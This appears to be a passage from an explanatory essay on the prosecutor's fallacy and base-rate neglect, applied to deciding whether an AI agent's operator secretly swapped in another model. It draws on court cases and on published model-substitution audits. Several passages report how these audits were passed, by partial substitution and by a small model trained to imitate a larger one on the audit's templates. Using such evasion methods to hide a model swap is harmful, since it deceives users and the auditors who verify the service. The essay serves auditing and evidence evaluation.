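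In Sally Clark's case the prosecution failed to compare the innocent explanation with the guilty one. Her first son died suddenly in December 1996 and her second in January 1998, each at about two months old and at home with her. At her trial the paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow put the chance of an unexplained natural death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. Scientific American's *Bad Science and Bad Statistics in the Courtroom Convict Innocent People* reports that the prosecution wanted the jury to read this as the chance that she was innocent. The jury convicted her in 1999.

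Squaring the figure assumes that the two deaths were independent, although children in one family may share a cause of death. The statistician Philip Dawid made this objection in an expert report for her appeal. He also explained that the jury should have compared the rarity of two natural deaths with the rarity of a mother killing two of her children. Mackor and Prakken work through his argument in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, using illustrative figures of 1 in 850,000 for two natural deaths and 1 in 1.7 million for two killings.

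There are two ways to calculate the probability of guilt. The first compares "she killed both children" with "she did not", which includes the possibility that both are still alive. The deaths are certain if she killed them and have a probability of 1 in 850,000 if she did not, so the Bayes factor is 850,000. The prior odds are about 1 to 1.7 million, so the posterior odds are 1 to 2. The second compares "both died because she killed them" with "both died naturally". Each hypothesis implies the deaths, so the Bayes factor is 1. The prior odds are 1 to 2, because killing is half as common as two natural deaths, and the posterior odds are the same. Both methods give a probability of guilt of about 33%, provided that other possibilities, such as one natural death and one killing, can be set aside.

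Mackor and Prakken suspect that the second way is less misleading in court, because a jury that hears only "850,000" can easily mistake it for the odds of guilt. They have not tested this on jurors. Clark's first appeal failed. According to Statistical Consultants Ltd, the courts overturned her convictions in 2003, after it emerged that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed microbiological reports suggesting that one son had died of natural causes.

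Dawid's comparison also applies to the running example. With its invented figures, about one log in 1,000 comes from an honest agent that picks D three or more times ($0.99 \times 0.0010$), and about one in 1,300 comes from a deviating agent that does so ($0.01 \times 0.075$). The two explanations are about equally rare, so an accuser who mentions only the rarity of the honest one makes the record look far more damning than it is.

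### Fifty-six collisions

The evidence in each of those cases was a single match or a pair of deaths. Mackor and Prakken describe a Dutch prosecution that is closer to a dispute about an AI agent, because the evidence was a long run of individually ordinary events. One couple had 56 collisions in car parks over 74 months. Prosecutors charged them with causing the collisions deliberately to defraud insurers, and the couple replied that they were bad drivers.

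An expert from the Dutch forensic institute compared two hypotheses. The first was that the couple had a normal risk of accidents and many of their collisions had a systematic cause. The second was that they had an extremely high risk and every collision was accidental. She reported that the evidence was more than a million times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. She used 0.91 for the probability of the evidence under the first, and insurers' data put it below one in a million under the second.

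That 0.91 is the probability that a normal driver has no accidental collisions in the period. It is the right number only if the first hypothesis includes exactly 56 deliberate collisions, and according to Mackor and Prakken the expert's report did not mention this assumption. They consider the calculation correct but highly misleading. Very few people stage 56 collisions in 74 months, so including that number in the hypothesis makes its prior probability much lower. A judge who sees only the ratio has no reason to lower the prior.

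Someone could do the same with an agent's log. Under the claimed policy, the exact sequence in the disputed log has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion. If an accuser proposes that the operator ran a program that always produces this sequence, the log is certain under that hypothesis, and the Bayes factor is about 1.1 trillion. But there are $4^{20}$ possible sequences, also about 1.1 trillion, and nobody had a reason to suspect this program rather than one written for any of the others. Dividing the prior probability of deviation evenly among all those programs cancels the Bayes factor almost exactly, so the log leaves the odds of deviation almost unchanged.

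The Dutch expert's hypotheses also left out drivers with a normal risk who had been extraordinarily unlucky, and bad drivers who staged some of their collisions. When two hypotheses do not cover all the possibilities, the odds between them do not give the probability of either. Mackor and Prakken therefore argue that experts should preferably not report on such pairs.

The trial court convicted the couple. Part of its reasoning drew on an insurers' study from another case, which committed the prosecutor's fallacy by concluding that 15 accidental collisions in nine years were so improbable that the accidents "must therefore be due to other causes than coincidence". The verdict may still have been right, because witnesses described the same method in every collision. Stichting VbV's *Stel betrokken bij 80 aanrijdingen int bijna 2 ton verzekeringsgeld*, which appears to concern the same couple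 but counts 80 collisions, says that the other party had to pay for the damage every time. Bad drivers would surely have been at fault in some of them, so this pattern is much better evidence of fraud rather than bad driving than the number of collisions is. The couple lost their first appeal, and a further appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court was pending when Mackor and Prakken wrote.

### Fallacious and correct sentences about an agent

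The fallacy is easy to miss because, as Cuellar (2025) argues in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, the two conditional probabilities sound equivalent when put into words. For example, "the chance that the claimed model produced this log" can mean the chance that the claimed model would produce such a log if it were running, or the chance that the claimed model was the one running, given the log. A listener may think a speaker who has calculated the first probability is reporting the second.

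The correct versions below state the assumption in an "if" clause or name the group a frequency applies to. The Bayes factor of 75 is for the substitute that picks D 5% of the time.

| Fallacious | Correct |
|---|---|
| The chance that the claimed model produced this log is 0.1%. | If the claimed policy was running, the chance of three or more picks of D was 0.1%. |
| There is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that this was luck. | About one honest log in a thousand looks like this by luck. |
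| The test rejected the claimed policy at the 0.1% level, so there is a 0.1% chance that we are accusing an honest operator. | At this threshold, the test flags 0.1% of honest operators. The share of flagged operators that are honest may be much higher. |
| The log is 75 times more probable under the substitute, so the odds are 75 to 1 that the operator used it. | The log is 75 times more probable under the substitute, so it multiplies the earlier odds of substitution by 75. |
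| Thousands of honest agents produce logs like this, so the log is worthless. | Honest agents do produce logs like this, but the substitute would produce them 75 times as often. |

### Comparing likelihoods without a prior

Some statisticians would object that one can reason from the record without a prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, defend likelihood as a measure of how well the data support a hypothesis, and stress that it is not the hypothesis's probability. On this view, an accuser commits no fallacy by saying that the log is 75 times more probable under the substitute than under the claimed policy, and therefore supports the substitute over it.

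This is correct. The comparison requires no base rate, and two adjudicators with opposite opinions of the operator can agree on it. But it does not justify the accuser's original sentence, which gave only the likelihood of the claimed policy. A likelihood of 0.0010 is evidence against the claimed policy only if some rival makes the log more probable.

The comparison also doesn't give the probability that the agent deviated. The likelihoods in the example, 0.0010 and 0.075, add up to 0.076, whereas the probabilities of two hypotheses that cover every possibility must add up to 1. In Lee and Pawitan's raven example, the likelihoods add up to more than 1. A sighted raven will be black with probability 1 if all ravens are black and 0.99 if 99% of them are, so one black raven gives both hypotheses a likelihood near 1, although they cannot both be true. Lee and Pawitan trace the prosecutor's fallacy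 to confusing likelihood with probability.

An accuser who reports both likelihoods can still make the error by treating their ratio as the odds of guilt. Cuellar shows that this amounts to assuming even prior odds. In her example, adapted from a real murder case, a zipper pull tab from a suspect's backyard is consistent with the victim's jacket. She supposes that the state contained 5 million matching tabs and 500 million others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 101. The prior odds that a tab picked at random came from that jacket are 1 to 505 million, so the posterior odds are 1 to 5 million.

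The 500 million is a guess, and Cuellar worries that the results may depend on it. A larger number raises the ratio but lowers the prior odds by the same factor, so the posterior odds don't change. The assumption that the tab was a random one from the whole state is more questionable, because it ignores whatever made the police suspect the owner of that backyard.

The size of the error depends on how far the true prior odds are from even. In the Australian case *R v Keir*, bone fragments turned up under a woman's house some years after she disappeared. An expert testified that the DNA profile was 660,000 times more likely if the bones came from a child of her parents, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence*. She was their only child, according to a case note by the legal-software company LEAP, and one issue in her husband's appeal was whether the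 trial judge had confused this ratio with the probability that the bones were hers. Even if the prior odds were as low as 1 to 100, the posterior odds would be 6,600 to 1, so the confusion would have made little difference to the question of whose bones they were. Accusations against AI agents seldom come with a ratio that large.

An adjudicator who knows only the likelihood ratio does not know how often the verdicts will be wrong, because that also depends on the prior odds. This is a problem for upholding accusations whenever the ratio passes a fixed threshold, which a defender of likelihoods could prefer on the grounds that prior odds are too contentious to use. Suppose the adjudicator upholds accusations based on the ratio of 75. If half of all agents run the substitute, about 1 in 76 of the operators found to have deviated will be honest. If only 1% of agents run it, about 57% of those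 operators will be honest.

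## The Bayes factor and the alternatives it compares

The factor of 75 for a substitute that picks D 5% of the time compares how often each policy yields three or more picks. The log shows exactly three, and an adjudicator who has the log should use that. For an agent that picks D with probability $q$, independently in each of 20 decisions, the probability of exactly three picks is

$$P(X = 3 \mid q) = \binom{20}{3}\, q^3 (1-q)^{17}$$

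The binomial coefficient is the same for every policy, so it cancels in the Bayes factor:

$$B(q) = \frac{q^3\,(1-q)^{17}}{0.01^3 \times 0.99^{17}}$$

For $q = 0.05$, this gives 62 instead of 75. "Three or more" also covers logs with four or five picks, which are stronger evidence for the substitute, but this log has exactly three.

| Substitute's probability of picking D | Probability of exactly three picks | Bayes factor |
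|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 62 |
| 0.10 | 19% | 198 |
| 0.15 | 24% | 253 |
| 0.25 | 13% | 139 |
| 0.50 | 0.11% | 1.1 |

The factor peaks at $q = 3/20$, the share of D in the log. A substitute policy that picks D half the time would usually pick it about ten times in 20 decisions, so three picks are nearly as rare for it as for the claimed policy, and the log hardly favours either. At $q = 0.6$ the factor is 0.04, so the log multiplies the odds of honesty against that substitution by about 23.

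So the same one-in-a-thousand record can be strong evidence of deviation, no evidence either way, or evidence against it, depending on which policy the accuser says the operator ran. Mortera and Dawid (2008) treat evidence in court this way in *Probability and evidence*, asking how it affects the comparison between the two sides' hypotheses. In a dispute over an agent, the operator's claimed policy is one hypothesis, and the accuser has to supply the other.

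### The other 17 decisions

$B(q)$ depends only on the picks of D. It is the right Bayes factor for the whole log only if the substitute splits its other picks among A, B and C in the claimed policy's proportions, 70 to 20 to 9.

Suppose the accuser alleges a substitute with no preferences, which picks each tool a quarter of the time. On the picks of D alone, the factor is 139. But the disputed log also has 12 picks of A, three of B and two of C, and the factor for all 20 decisions is

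$$\frac{0.25^{20}}{0.70^{12} \times 0.20^3 \times 0.09^2 \times 0.01^3} \approx 1.01$$

The three picks of D favour the substitute by a factor of 15,625, and the picks of B and C favour it by a further factor of 15. The 12 picks of A favour the claimed policy by a factor of about 232,000, which roughly cancels the other two factors combined. An accuser who reports only the rare actions therefore omits most of the evidence in the operator's favour.

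Partial substitution changes the result again. If a substitute that picks D half the time handles a randomly chosen fifth of the decisions, the agent's overall probability of picking D is $0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.108$. The Bayes factor from the logged picks of D is then 214, compared with 1.1 if the same model handled every decision. An operator can therefore refute the accusation by showing that the suspected model usually picks D far more often than the log shows only if the accuser alleged full substitution.

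### When the accuser cannot name the substitute

An accuser seldom knows $q$. The probability of the record under "some deviation" is then an average over the possible deviations, each weighted by how probable it would be if the operator had deviated. Dividing by the probability under the claimed policy turns this into an average of Bayes factors:

$$B = \sum_i w_i\, B(q_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

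If three candidate models pick D with probabilities 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50, and each is equally likely to be the substitute, the factor is $(6.7 + 198 + 1.1)/3$, or about 69. If the accuser has no candidates and weights every $q$ from 0 to 1 equally, each count of D from 0 to 20 has probability 1/21, and the factor for exactly three picks is about 50.

The Bayes factor depends as much on the weights given to the alternative policies as on the log. Spreading the weight evenly over the range from 0 to 0.2 gives a factor of 156, because it puts no weight on the substitutes that would have picked D far more than three times. A vague accusation gets a lower factor, as it should, because most of the policies it covers would have made a different log more likely.

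The best source of weights is the behaviour of real candidate models in the same situations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* takes this approach with text. Its audit, IRIS, collects random numbers and strings from a trusted reference endpoint and from a library of possible substitutes, then fixes its thresholds before querying the suspect endpoint. If the replies match nothing in the library well enough, IRIS reports the substitute as unknown and gives only a lower bound on the share of requests the substitute handled. An accuser could apply the same method to tool choices by running the cheaper models that an operator might plausibly use through the recorded situations.

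The accuser must not read the log first and then pick the alternative that fits it best. In the running example, this means choosing $q = 0.15$ and reporting a Bayes factor of 253. For a log with no picks of D, the same procedure chooses $q = 0$ and gives a factor of 1.2. With one pick it gives 2.3, and with two it gives 18. Under this procedure, no log can count in the operator's favour, because the best-fitting $q$ always fits at least as well as 0.01.

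If the alternative is fixed in advance, the Bayes factor averages at most 1 over honest logs, because multiplying each possible log's probability under the claimed policy by its Bayes factor gives its probability under the alternative, and those probabilities add up to 1. At most one honest log in 100 can therefore reach a factor of 100. By contrast, the fitted factor averages about 6.3 over honest logs of 20 decisions. Dividing 253 by 6.3 removes the advantage of fitting and leaves about 40, close to the result of spreading the weight evenly from 0 to 1.

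An accuser who tries 12 candidate models against the log and names only the one with the highest Bayes factor has also fitted the alternative to the log, even without maximising a formula. If all 12 were equally plausible beforehand, the factor for "one of these models" is the average of the 12 factors, including those for models that would hardly ever have produced the log.

### The most that a p-value can show

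Many audits end in a p-value and name no alternative. There is still a rough limit to how strong the evidence can be. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, proposed a formula that converts a p-value into odds. Turned round to give the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis, it is

$$B_{\max} = -\frac{1}{e\,p \ln p} \qquad \text{for } p < 1/e \approx 0.37$$

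The formula can be derived from the distribution of p-values. If the null hypothesis is true and the measure is continuous, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their density is 1. Suppose that under a deviation small p-values are more likely, with density $\xi p^{\xi - 1}$ for some $\xi$ between 0 and 1. The closer $\xi$ is to 0, the more the p-values concentrate near 0. The Bayes factor for an observed $p$ is this density divided by 1. It is largest at $\xi = -1/\ln p$, and substituting that value into the density gives the formula. The formula therefore uses the $\xi$ that most favors the accuser, given the observed p-value.

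Even so, the Bayes factors are modest. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a factor of at most about 2.5, one of 0.01 to at most about 8, and one of 0.001 to at most about 53. With even prior odds, a p-value of 0.05 leaves at least a 29% probability that the null hypothesis is true. Miao and colleagues report no p-value below 0.0001 in their relay audit, and the limit at that value is about 400.

Berger and Delampady (1987) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Testing Precise Hypotheses* without assuming a density for the p-value. They found that, in normal and binomial problems, the smallest posterior probability of the null hypothesis over wide classes of priors is much larger than the p-value. In both papers, a precise hypothesis fixes a quantity at a single value or nearly so, as the claimed policy fixes the probability of D at 0.01.

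Some alternatives give Bayes factors above this limit. In the running example the tail probability is 0.0010, for which the formula gives 53, but $B(0.10)$ is 198 and the even spread from 0 to 0.2 gives 156. The derivation's assumptions fail here because with 20 decisions the tail probability can take only a few values (1, 0.18, 0.017, 0.0010 and so on), and a substitute with $q$ near 0.15 often makes three picks instead of producing a smooth spread of p-values that favours the very smallest. *Lower Bounds on Bayes Factors for Point Null Hypotheses*, the documentation for a program that applies the formula, calls the result an approximation for wide classes of prior distributions. The limit is a useful check on someone who has only a p-value and claims overwhelming evidence. An accuser who wants to claim more needs a specific alternative, chosen before reading the log, and a reason for choosing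 it.

A p-value of exactly 0.05 is also much weaker evidence than the verdict "rejected at the 5% level", which covers every p-value up to 0.05, including very small ones. If the test rejects every deviating endpoint and 5% of honest ones, the verdict multiplies the odds of deviation by 20. Someone who then learns that the p-value was 0.049 should replace the 20 with a figure that can hardly exceed 2.5. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, treat the test's power (its probability of detecting a deviation) divided by its false-positive rate as the relevant ratio before the data arrive, and the Bayes factor for the observed data as the relevant ratio afterwards.

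### Innocent explanations of the same record

So far, "the agent did not deviate" has meant that it picked D with probability 0.01. Honest operators may have other ways to produce the log. Suppose that an operator's terms permit a setting it has not disclosed, that under this setting the claimed model picks D 10% of the time, and that 1% of honest operators use it. The probability of the record under honesty is now an average too. Against a substitute that also picks D 10% of the time, the factor becomes

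$$\frac{198}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 198} \approx 67$$

The setting is rare, but it accounts for about two thirds of the honest logs with exactly three picks of D. If 5% of honest operators use the setting, the Bayes factor falls to about 18.

Collecting more of the same evidence will not restore the Bayes factor to its earlier strength. For a log of 40 decisions with six picks of D, the factor would be 198 squared, or about 39,000, if the innocent setting were left out. Including the setting, with a 1% probability that an honest operator has it, reduces the factor to just under 100, and a longer log of this kind cannot raise it above 100. In general, if there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that an honest operator's record has an innocent cause that explains it as well as deviation does, the factor cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$.

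An innocent cause that explains the record less well lowers the Bayes factor less. Raising the temperature to 1.5 makes the claimed model pick D about 3% of the time. If 5% of honest operators used that temperature, the Bayes factor from the picks of D would fall from 198 to about 89.

To get past the ceiling, the adjudicator needs evidence that distinguishes the innocent cause from the deviation. They could ask the operator for its configuration history, or run the claimed model under the suspected setting and check whether it reproduces features of the log that the substitute model would not.

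Forensic scientists met the same ceiling with DNA. William Thompson, who had named the prosecutor's fallacy with Schumann, returned to the subject in Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. When courts first heard DNA evidence, a number of experts testified that false positives were impossible. The paper calls this wrong in principle and shows that even a small probability of error can greatly reduce the value of a match. Let $m$ be the probability that an unrelated person's profile matches, and $f$ the probability that the laboratory reports a match when there is none. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio for a reported match is

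$$\frac{1}{m + f\,(1-m)}$$

With $m$ at one in a billion and $f$ at one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000, not a billion, and a rarer profile would change it almost not at all. According to *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, courts routinely hear $m$ in DNA cases but have rarely heard $f$. An accuser who calculates the chance of a log under one fixed configuration is likewise presenting $m$ and leaving out $f$.

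Undisclosed configurations are common. Wang and colleagues compared the token counts reported by 75 endpoints with those expected from each model's official chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, and found that 44% of the endpoints departed from the template. Some were adding hidden system prompts. Many such changes are probably too small to affect which tool an agent picks, so 44% is not a value for $\varepsilon$ in the formula above. But the finding does rule out treating one reference configuration as the only honest one.

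Two audits of text show the effect on verdicts. *IRIS* flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same named model. The paper attributes these flags to quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision) and to differences in the low-level code that runs the model. Whether quantization is innocent depends on what the operator promised. *API-TAIL* tested whether an audit needs to allow for repetition and presence penalties, settings that discourage a model from reusing words. When it removed these from the list of legitimate configurations, the audit flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of trials with short replies. With them included, the highest false-alarm rate among ordinary honest endpoints in that test was 3.5%.

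### From audit error rates to Bayes factors

Nobody can write down a formula for every honest configuration and every substitute. An auditor can instead run the audit on endpoints whose models are known, and count. The Bayes factor of a flag is then

$$\frac{\text{share of substituted endpoints flagged}}{\text{share of honest endpoints flagged}}$$

A pass has a factor too, the share of substituted endpoints that pass divided by the share of honest ones that do.

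AgentProv, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most relevant audit for an agent because it tests tool choices instead of text. It uses 20 templates, each with a neutral request and several tools that could fulfil it. For example, a template might offer three calendar tools and ask the model to schedule a meeting without naming one. The tool descriptions are similar in length and structure, and the order of the tools changes between requests. The auditor sends each template 50 times to the suspect endpoint and 50 times to a trusted copy of the claimed model. A reply with no tool call, or a malformed one, counts as a separate outcome.

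The auditor then calculates, for each template, the share of replies with each outcome at each endpoint, squares the differences between the two endpoints' shares, and adds the squares to get a distance. The permutation test shuffles the endpoint labels 1,000 times within each template and recalculates the distance each time. If both endpoints follow the same policy, the labels are arbitrary, so the real distance should look like one of the shuffled distances. The audit flags the endpoint if the real distance exceeds 95% of them.

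Wang and colleagues tested AgentProv on all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. It told the two models apart in every pair and never flagged a model that was compared with itself. Two text audits did about as well under these conditions. Model Equality Testing (MET) compares the distributions of two endpoints' replies. RUT, a rank-based uniformity test, checks how probable an endpoint's words are under the claimed model. Both detected all 630 substitutions, but RUT wrongly flagged two of the 36 models.

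AgentProv, MET and RUT differed once the honest endpoints had system prompts. Wang and colleagues tested five models with three system prompts each: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so every flag for model substitution was a false positive. AgentProv flagged 1 of the 15 combinations (7%), MET flagged 10 (67%) and RUT flagged 8 (53%). MET flagged three of the five models even when the prompt was a single space. AgentProv's one false positive was a small Gemma model that changed the format of its tool calls under the customer-service prompt.

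Wang and colleagues measured the 100% detection rate without the added prompts. Assuming it stays at 100% with them, a flag has a Bayes factor of about 15 for AgentProv, 1.5 for MET and 1.9 for RUT. The false-positive rates are also very uncertain, because each comes from only 15 trials. For AgentProv, one false positive in 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, which would reduce the factor to below 4.

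The 100% figure also applies only when one model replaces another on every request, so an accuser who alleges partial substitution or imitation cannot use it. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini on half the requests, AgentProv passed the endpoint. It passed a similar mixture for GPT-5.4 when the cheaper model handled 60% of requests. It also passed a small model that they had trained to imitate a larger one's answers to the audit's own templates, though it detected that model on templates outside the training set.

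*API-TAIL* shows how much the Bayes factor depends on the alleged substitute. In tests with 200 requests and short replies from the Qwen model, a tenth of the requests went to a substitute. The audit detected this in 33% of trials when the substitute was the Qwen model's previous release, and in all trials when it was a DeepSeek model. Dividing these detection rates by 3.5%, the highest false-alarm rate for honest endpoints, gives factors of about 9 and 29. With longer replies, the audit failed to detect one deployment of the previous release at the same rate of substitution. A flag in that test is therefore no evidence that the operator was substituting that deployment for a tenth of requests, however rarely honest endpoints are flagged.

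### The same audits under other conditions

The audit in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical questions about obscure facts at the edge of the claimed model's knowledge. On such questions, a model often repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models give different ones. The audit first measures how often the genuine model's answers differ from its own stored answers, then flags an endpoint whose answers differ from them significantly more often.

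They tested KBF and four rivals on five models in six configurations, which combined role prompts (such as customer support or medical triage) with temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and, in some cases, retrieved documents. This made 30 trials with honest endpoints and 60 with substitutes. MET flagged all 60 substitutes but also 29 of the 30 honest endpoints, so its flag has a Bayes factor of $1/0.967$, or about 1.03. An auditor who reported only the perfect detection rate would be accurate but would leave out that the flag is almost no evidence of substitution. ZeroPrint, an audit that measures how replies change when the auditor alters the wording of a request, flagged 45 of 60 substitutes and 23 of 30 honest endpoints, a slightly higher rate among the honest ones.

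*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower error rates for two audits, MET and LLMmap. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions and names the known model whose answers are most similar. The researchers built three honest endpoints and three that substituted a different model, and ran the audits on them repeatedly.

| Audit | Tested by | Conditions | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutes flagged | Factor of a flag |
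|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProv | Wang and colleagues | Added system prompts | 1 of 15 | 630 of 630, without added prompts | about 15 |
| MET | Wang and colleagues | Added system prompts | 10 of 15 | 630 of 630, without added prompts | 1.5 |
| MET | Zhang and colleagues | Six constructed endpoints | 4.7% | 81% | 17 |
| MET | Fang and colleagues | Six configurations | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 | 1.03 |
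| LLMmap | Zhang and colleagues | Six constructed endpoints | 3% | 95% | 32 |
| LLMmap | Fang and colleagues | Six configurations | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 | 1.2 |
| IRIS | Fang and colleagues | Six configurations | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 | 4 |

LLMmap's measured false-positive rate differs between studies even without changes of configuration. It was 3% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but Fang and colleagues saw LLMmap flag 5 of 16 honest endpoints that they compared with their own reference. At a detection rate of 95%, these results give Bayes factors of 32 and 3. The 3% is based on many decisions about only three honest endpoints, so it is little help in estimating how the rate varies between endpoints. Fang and colleagues' result is imprecise because they tested each endpoint only once. Both teams also had to adapt LLMmap to newer models and may have done so differently.

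Researchers who compare a new audit with older ones have an interest in the result, and they may know how to use only one of the audits well. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that IRIS detected a 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.017, for pairs of models that differ enough to qualify. Those figures give a Bayes factor of 50, compared with 4 for Fang and colleagues' test of full substitution.

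An adjudicator should use rates from conditions that resemble the disputed endpoint's. If those conditions are unknown, the false-positive rate is an average over the conditions an honest endpoint might be running under. Suppose that half of all honest endpoints add a system prompt like those in Wang and colleagues' test, and that an audit flags 5% of the others, the rate its threshold is set to allow. MET would then flag about 36% of honest endpoints, so its flag would have a Bayes factor below 3, again assuming perfect detection. AgentProv's flag would have a Bayes factor of about 17.

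An accuser also cannot multiply the Bayes factors of two audits as if they were independent, because one innocent cause can trigger both. In Wang and colleagues' test with system prompts, 7 of the 15 honest combinations drew flags from both MET and RUT. If both always detect a substitute, two flags together have a factor of $15/7$, or 2.1. Multiplying their separate factors, 1.5 and 1.9, would give about 2.8. The error is small here because each flag was weak evidence. It could be large for two audits that are each reliable under ordinary conditions but fail under the same unusual one.

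### No false alarms in 30 trials

In the test with six configurations, KBF flagged all 60 substitutes and none of the 30 honest endpoints. Thirty trials are too few to establish that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were 5%, 30 independent trials would still produce no false alarms 21% of the time. The results therefore don't justify an infinite Bayes factor (100% divided by 0%), which would let a single flag prove substitution whatever the prior odds.

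The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound by asking how high the rate $f$ could be before such a clean result became improbable. For a one-sided 95% bound,

$$(1-f)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

The false-positive rate could thus be nearly 10%, and the Bayes factor for a flag could be as low as about 10. Another approach is to average over the possible rates. If all values of $f$ from 0 to 1 were equally plausible beforehand, then after 30 clean trials the probability that the next honest endpoint triggers a false alarm is 1/32. Treating the 60 detections the same way gives a factor of about 31. This average depends on a starting assumption, as every average over alternatives does, but the resulting factor is always finite.

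KBF's design allows some false positives, since it flags an endpoint when the p-value falls below 0.05. Fang and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method to put a 99% upper bound on the rate at which the genuine model disagrees with its stored answers. They then judge the suspect endpoint against that bound rather than the observed rate.

They also report no false alarms in 16 honest trials without configuration changes, and none in 28 more with a larger set of models. If all 74 trials were independent, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would fall to about 4%, and the Bayes factor would be at least about 24. But the 30 trials with changed configurations tested only five models, six times each. If an unusual model tends to trigger a false alarm in every configuration or in none, those trials provide little more evidence than five would. Five trials without a false alarm are compatible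 with a false-positive rate of 45%, at which a flag would only about double the odds of substitution.

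## Base-rate neglect

An adjudicator can avoid the prosecutor's fallacy and get the Bayes factor right but still misjudge the case by neglecting the base rate. The log with exactly three picks of D is 198 times as probable under a substitute that picks D 10% of the time as under the claimed policy. An adjudicator who reports this ratio correctly is still neglecting the base rate if it leaves them almost certain that the agent deviated, and they would be just as certain whether one in four comparable operators deviates or one in a thousand.

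*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses "neglect" for both ignoring the base rate and grossly underweighting it. An adjudicator who leaves out the base rate may still describe the evidence correctly, whereas one who commits the prosecutor's fallacy mistakes one probability for another. The two errors often occur together, because someone who has already taken 0.1% as the probability of honesty sees no need for a prior.

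Neglecting the base rate can also favour the operator. Suppose that nine in ten comparable operators run the substitute policy, which picks D 10% of the time instead of the claimed 1%, and that a log of 20 decisions contains no picks of D. The Bayes factor for deviation is $(0.90/0.99)^{20}$, or about 0.15. An adjudicator who ignores the base rate and starts from even odds will put the probability of deviation at 13%. Starting from the base-rate odds of 9 to 1 gives 57%.

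### The running example in counts

A hypothetical set of 10,000 records, each of 20 decisions, contains ten from agents running the 10% substitute and 9,990 from agents following the claimed policy. The substitute picks D exactly three times in 19% of its records, or about 1.9 of the ten. The claimed policy does so in only 0.096% of its records, but that is about 9.6 of the 9,990. An accuser who brought a case over every such record would be correct about one time in six.

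If 2,500 of the 10,000 records came from deviating agents instead, about 475 of those would show three picks of D, compared with about seven of the honest records. The same log would then be nearly conclusive evidence of deviation. The table gives the probability of deviation at several base rates for three Bayes factors from the running example. The factor is 198 for a substitute that picks D 10% of the time and 62 for one that picks D 5% of the time. For the 10% substitute, the factor drops to 18 if 5% of honest operators use a permitted setting that makes the claimed model also pick D 10% of the time.

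| Base rate of deviation | Factor of 18 | Factor of 62 | Factor of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 39% | 67% |
| 5% | 49% | 77% | 91% |
| 25% | 86% | 95% | 98.5% |
| Base rate needed for 95% | 51% | 23% | 8.8% |

The last row follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so reaching 95% with a factor of $B$ requires prior odds of $19/B$, which is a base rate of $19/(19+B)$. Two adjudicators can therefore agree on every entry in the log and on the factor of 198, yet reach opposite verdicts because one believes 1% of such operators deviate and the other believes 25% do. They would need evidence from outside the log, such as audits of the market, to narrow that disagreement.

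A very low prior can outweigh evidence that looks damning. *Statistical Analyses in the case of an Italian nurse* (2022) examines the use of patient death rates as evidence against a nurse accused of murder. Even with the strong mortality evidence claimed against her, the probability of guilt stayed very close to the prior.

### The cab problem

The best-known experiment on base rates concerns a hit-and-run accident at night. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman give, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and a court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so

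$$\frac{P(\text{Blue} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{Green} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.15}{0.85} = \frac{12}{17}$$

and the probability that the cab was Blue is 41%. The median answer is typically 80%, which is also the most common one. The respondents could use a base rate when they had nothing else. When the experimenters left the witness out, almost everyone answered 15%.

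Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem with the colours reversed, mainly to applicants sitting a university entrance exam. Of those who answered it, 36% said 80%, and only about 10% came close to 41%. Reordering the information did not help, nor did changing the base rate or the witness's reliability. A similar problem by another researcher omitted the base rate, and respondents gave no sign of noticing.

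Either of two errors can produce an answer of 80%. The respondent may have transposed the conditional, as in the prosecutor's fallacy, or may have understood that the report favours Blue by 4 to 1 but applied that ratio to even prior odds.

Another of Bar-Hillel's problems distinguishes base-rate neglect from the prosecutor's fallacy. The suicide rate among young adults is three times as high for single people as for married people, and 80% of the age group is married. Respondents had to estimate how many of 100 suicides were single people. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by the ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 of the 100. Of 37 respondents, 16 answered 75, which is correct only if the two groups are the same size. That figure isn't in the problem, so they could not have got it by transposing a stated probability. They seem to have used the ratio correctly and left out the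 prior.

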